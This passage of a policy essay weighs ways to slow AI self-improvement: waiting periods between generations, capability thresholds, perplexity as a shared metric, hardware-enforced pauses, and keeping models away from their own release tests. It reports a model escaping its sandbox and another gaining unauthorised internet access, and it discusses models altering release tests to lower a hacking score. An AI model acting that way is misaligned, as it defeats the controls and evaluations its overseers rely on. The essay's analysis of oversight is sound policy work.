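If each model helps build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The 14-day wait would hardly affect a company that trains two or three major models a year. It would matter if agents learned to build a successor within days, the situation Amodei wants to avoid. The previous model could also continue research during the wait, so automated research would continue one generation behind the newest model.

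A licence could go further by making permission for automated research depend on who controls the tests. Chan and colleagues say policymakers may have to consider minimum levels of human involvement. Inspectors would find it hard to tell real involvement from quick, formal approval. Someone would also have to decide whether repairing a verifier counts as research, safety work or routine maintenance.

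OpenAI proposes to limit how far AI can exceed human abilities. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on November 30, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeds their understanding. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. This builds on a November 22 essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

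*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki proposes perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. A company can calculate perplexity with little extra computation while training a model, before it has built any agent.

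But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also wouldn't reflect improvements to the harness, such as those the Darwin Gödel Machine made, because the underlying model stays the same.

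Amodei welcomes the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability. The two companies differ mainly over who should decide. Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI's essay relies on agreement among developers. The essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. If developers checked the monitoring threshold with their own tests, a model that repaired those tests could influence whether its developer was allowed to continue.

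### A pause or a ban

Some critics think limiting the speed of AI development is too weak a measure. In a September statement for the Future of Life Institute, *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. The institute's 2025 open letter for a prohibition on superintelligence gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, asks developers to stop building self-improving AI and work instead on specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes.

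A pause on training would prevent harm from new models for as long as it lasted, but it would also delay their benefits in medicine and science. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also argues in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He thinks researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

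Enforcement might work through hardware. In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years in which manufacturers would limit production to "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. Wesley Holliday, a co-author, explains the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A few companies control much of the chip supply chain, so inspectors would have relatively few factories to watch. Existing chips that can train models would need separate controls.

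Even under this pause, agents could still build evaluations. Writing a verifier only requires running a model, which they could do on inference-only chips. They could also keep redesigning their own harnesses and choosing the best version. The Wednesday repair would not happen, but only because the company would have no new model to release.

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a less drastic scheme in which a developer pauses certain work whenever its model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and other developers are told so that they can pause too. Changing the hacking score from 24% to 18% could then decide whether the whole industry paused. Stricter consequences therefore make it more important to keep the model away from the test, and give the company a stronger reason to look for favourable bugs.

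### From a letter in July to new limits in November

The debate over slowing AI development grew quickly in the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic asked developers to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). On July 28, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. By early August, the letter had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Pachocki, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

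The letter asks for less than its title suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz also reads it as a request to prepare for future coordination. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic regulation may be a good place to start, although the letter focuses on an international effort.

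The signatories are appealing to a government because a company that slows down alone may lose ground. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each gains by continuing, regardless of what the others do. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed joining rivals in a voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September. Amodei's essay, published that month, proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among democratic countries and then global coordination. When it came out, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development.

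Companies did sometimes slow down alone.

| Date | What stopped or slowed | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some frontier training | An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | An internal model had gained unauthorised internet access |
| November 2026 | Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training to January | It wanted better security and alignment, and reported no incident |

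*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) covered the August pause, which Axios reported had lasted two weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes the incident that led to the September pause. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that by December 1 it was unclear whether that pause was still in force. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, and that Amodei said the company would extend it if progress on safety or security was unsatisfactory by January.

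These episodes weaken the claim that no company can ever slow down alone, but they are modest examples. Both OpenAI pauses followed embarrassing incidents. OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position and that a developer acting alone can't tell whether others are also pausing. Both companies also kept releasing frontier models, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, Freedom Bunker reports.

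The US government has interfered with releases too. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of a model. The government can evidently stop a model, even under a president who dismisses calls for regulation.

Congress may become more willing to write such powers into law after Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice. But the new majority hasn't settled on a plan, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that the White House might not welcome a bill.

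### The case for restriction

Errors can compound when each generation of models helps to test the next. If each generation's test kept 95% of the previous one's standard, about 60% of the original standard would remain after ten generations (0.95^10). Nobody has measured the real rate. A fixed set of human-labelled examples can stop the drift, as in the Red Queen system, at least for the qualities those examples cover. The argument therefore supports a rule about trusted examples more directly than it supports a ban on AI-built tests.

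Human review can become a formality, and reviewers on public AI projects already comment much less per line than they did in 2024. Chan and colleagues describe this as a growing "oversight gap" between the oversight that research needs and what it gets. They also explain that automation could narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs, people can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable for human staff, and automating routine work frees researchers to check more. But researchers may spend that time making models more capable, and a company left to itself will probably divide it between checking and capability work.

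Competition also pushes companies to rush. In the Wednesday case, a careful search for rejected attacks could take until Monday, and a rival might release first. Amodei replies that competition can also improve safety. He writes that when new employees tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies often become more interested in it. This may work for practices that job applicants can see, but probably not for a verifier that nobody outside the company knows about, so release tests are a good candidate for a legal rule.

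### The case against restriction

Automated checking finds faults that people miss. BenchGuard identified errors in tests that experts had already reviewed, and a rule that kept models away from all evaluations would leave such errors in place. A broad ban on agents working against automated scorers could also block useful research outside AI. According to Business Standard, Anthropic said in October that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits by proposing a design, getting a score from an automated evaluator and trying again, with no human input between rounds. These arguments are convincing against a broad ban but weak against a restriction that covers only release tests and lets the model report what it finds.

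Safety research needs automation as well. Anthropic already uses automated alignment researchers, and its 14-day wait exempts safety work. Without the exemption, a limit on automated research could slow the work that makes models safer while developers kept using older models for everything else. But the exemption is also a way around the rule, because if an agent builds a better test for deception, a developer can use that test to train a more capable model. A regulator could allow the safety work and still require people to approve any change to the tests used for release.

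Critics can fairly object that detailed rules write today's methods into law. A limit based on training operations would miss gains from better harnesses, and one based on perplexity would miss gains from longer reasoning. Rules about decisions should last longer. A ban on relying on a release test that the model under test has altered would make sense whether the test is a human-written script, a model judge or a method that doesn't exist yet.

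American rules don't bind developers in China. Amodei would combine domestic limits with stronger export controls on chips, and he estimated that American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of such a lead, so repeated delays could erase it. Disclosure takes hours, and having an engineer make a repair instead of the model may add days. Competition with China is therefore a serious argument against a long pause, but it gives little reason to leave AI-repaired release tests unregulated.

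### Whether automated research sustains its own acceleration

The case for a speed limit depends partly on how fast AI is improving itself. Amodei wrote in September that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the same month that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Both work for companies that sell AI models, although Amodei used the claim to argue for slowing down.

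Cunningham and colleagues find the feedback still too weak for the process to sustain itself, as does the writer Ramez Naam in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Flat results are hard to reconcile with a runaway process, but results on one company's tasks can't rule one out elsewhere.

AI can speed up its own development without setting off such a process. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI helps researchers find a further 5%, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on. The total levels off near 20%. Automation has doubled the original gain, which a company would notice, but the acceleration sustains itself only if each gain produces another at least as large. If each gain were 1.2 times as large as the last, for example, the gains would keep growing until something else limited them. Amodei's observation and the sceptics'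 conclusion could therefore both be right.

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could strengthen. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists obstacles such as costly experiments, the need to retrain models and new ideas becoming harder to find, but argues that none is certain to prevent much faster progress. Chan and colleagues add that many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel around the clock, given enough computing power. According to Exame, more than 20 researchers published tentative extrapolations in September suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. These forecasts assume that trends on tasks with clear scores will carry over to research where people still disagree about what counts as a good result.

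A waiting period is attractive under this uncertainty because it has little downside if the feedback stays weak. Under Amodei's proposal, a company would go without its newest model's help for two to three months, but it could keep using the previous model, and if feedback were weak, the newer one would have added little to its research. A company whose agents could build a successor in days would have to stop and study the new model first. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a commentator who has no idea how to measure a speed limit, but a regulator can enforce a waiting period by counting days. A long pause is harder to justify because its downside is large even if the sceptics are right. The case for keeping a model away from its own release tests doesn't depend on this dispute, because one favourable repair can lead to a dangerous release even if AI research never speeds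 up again.
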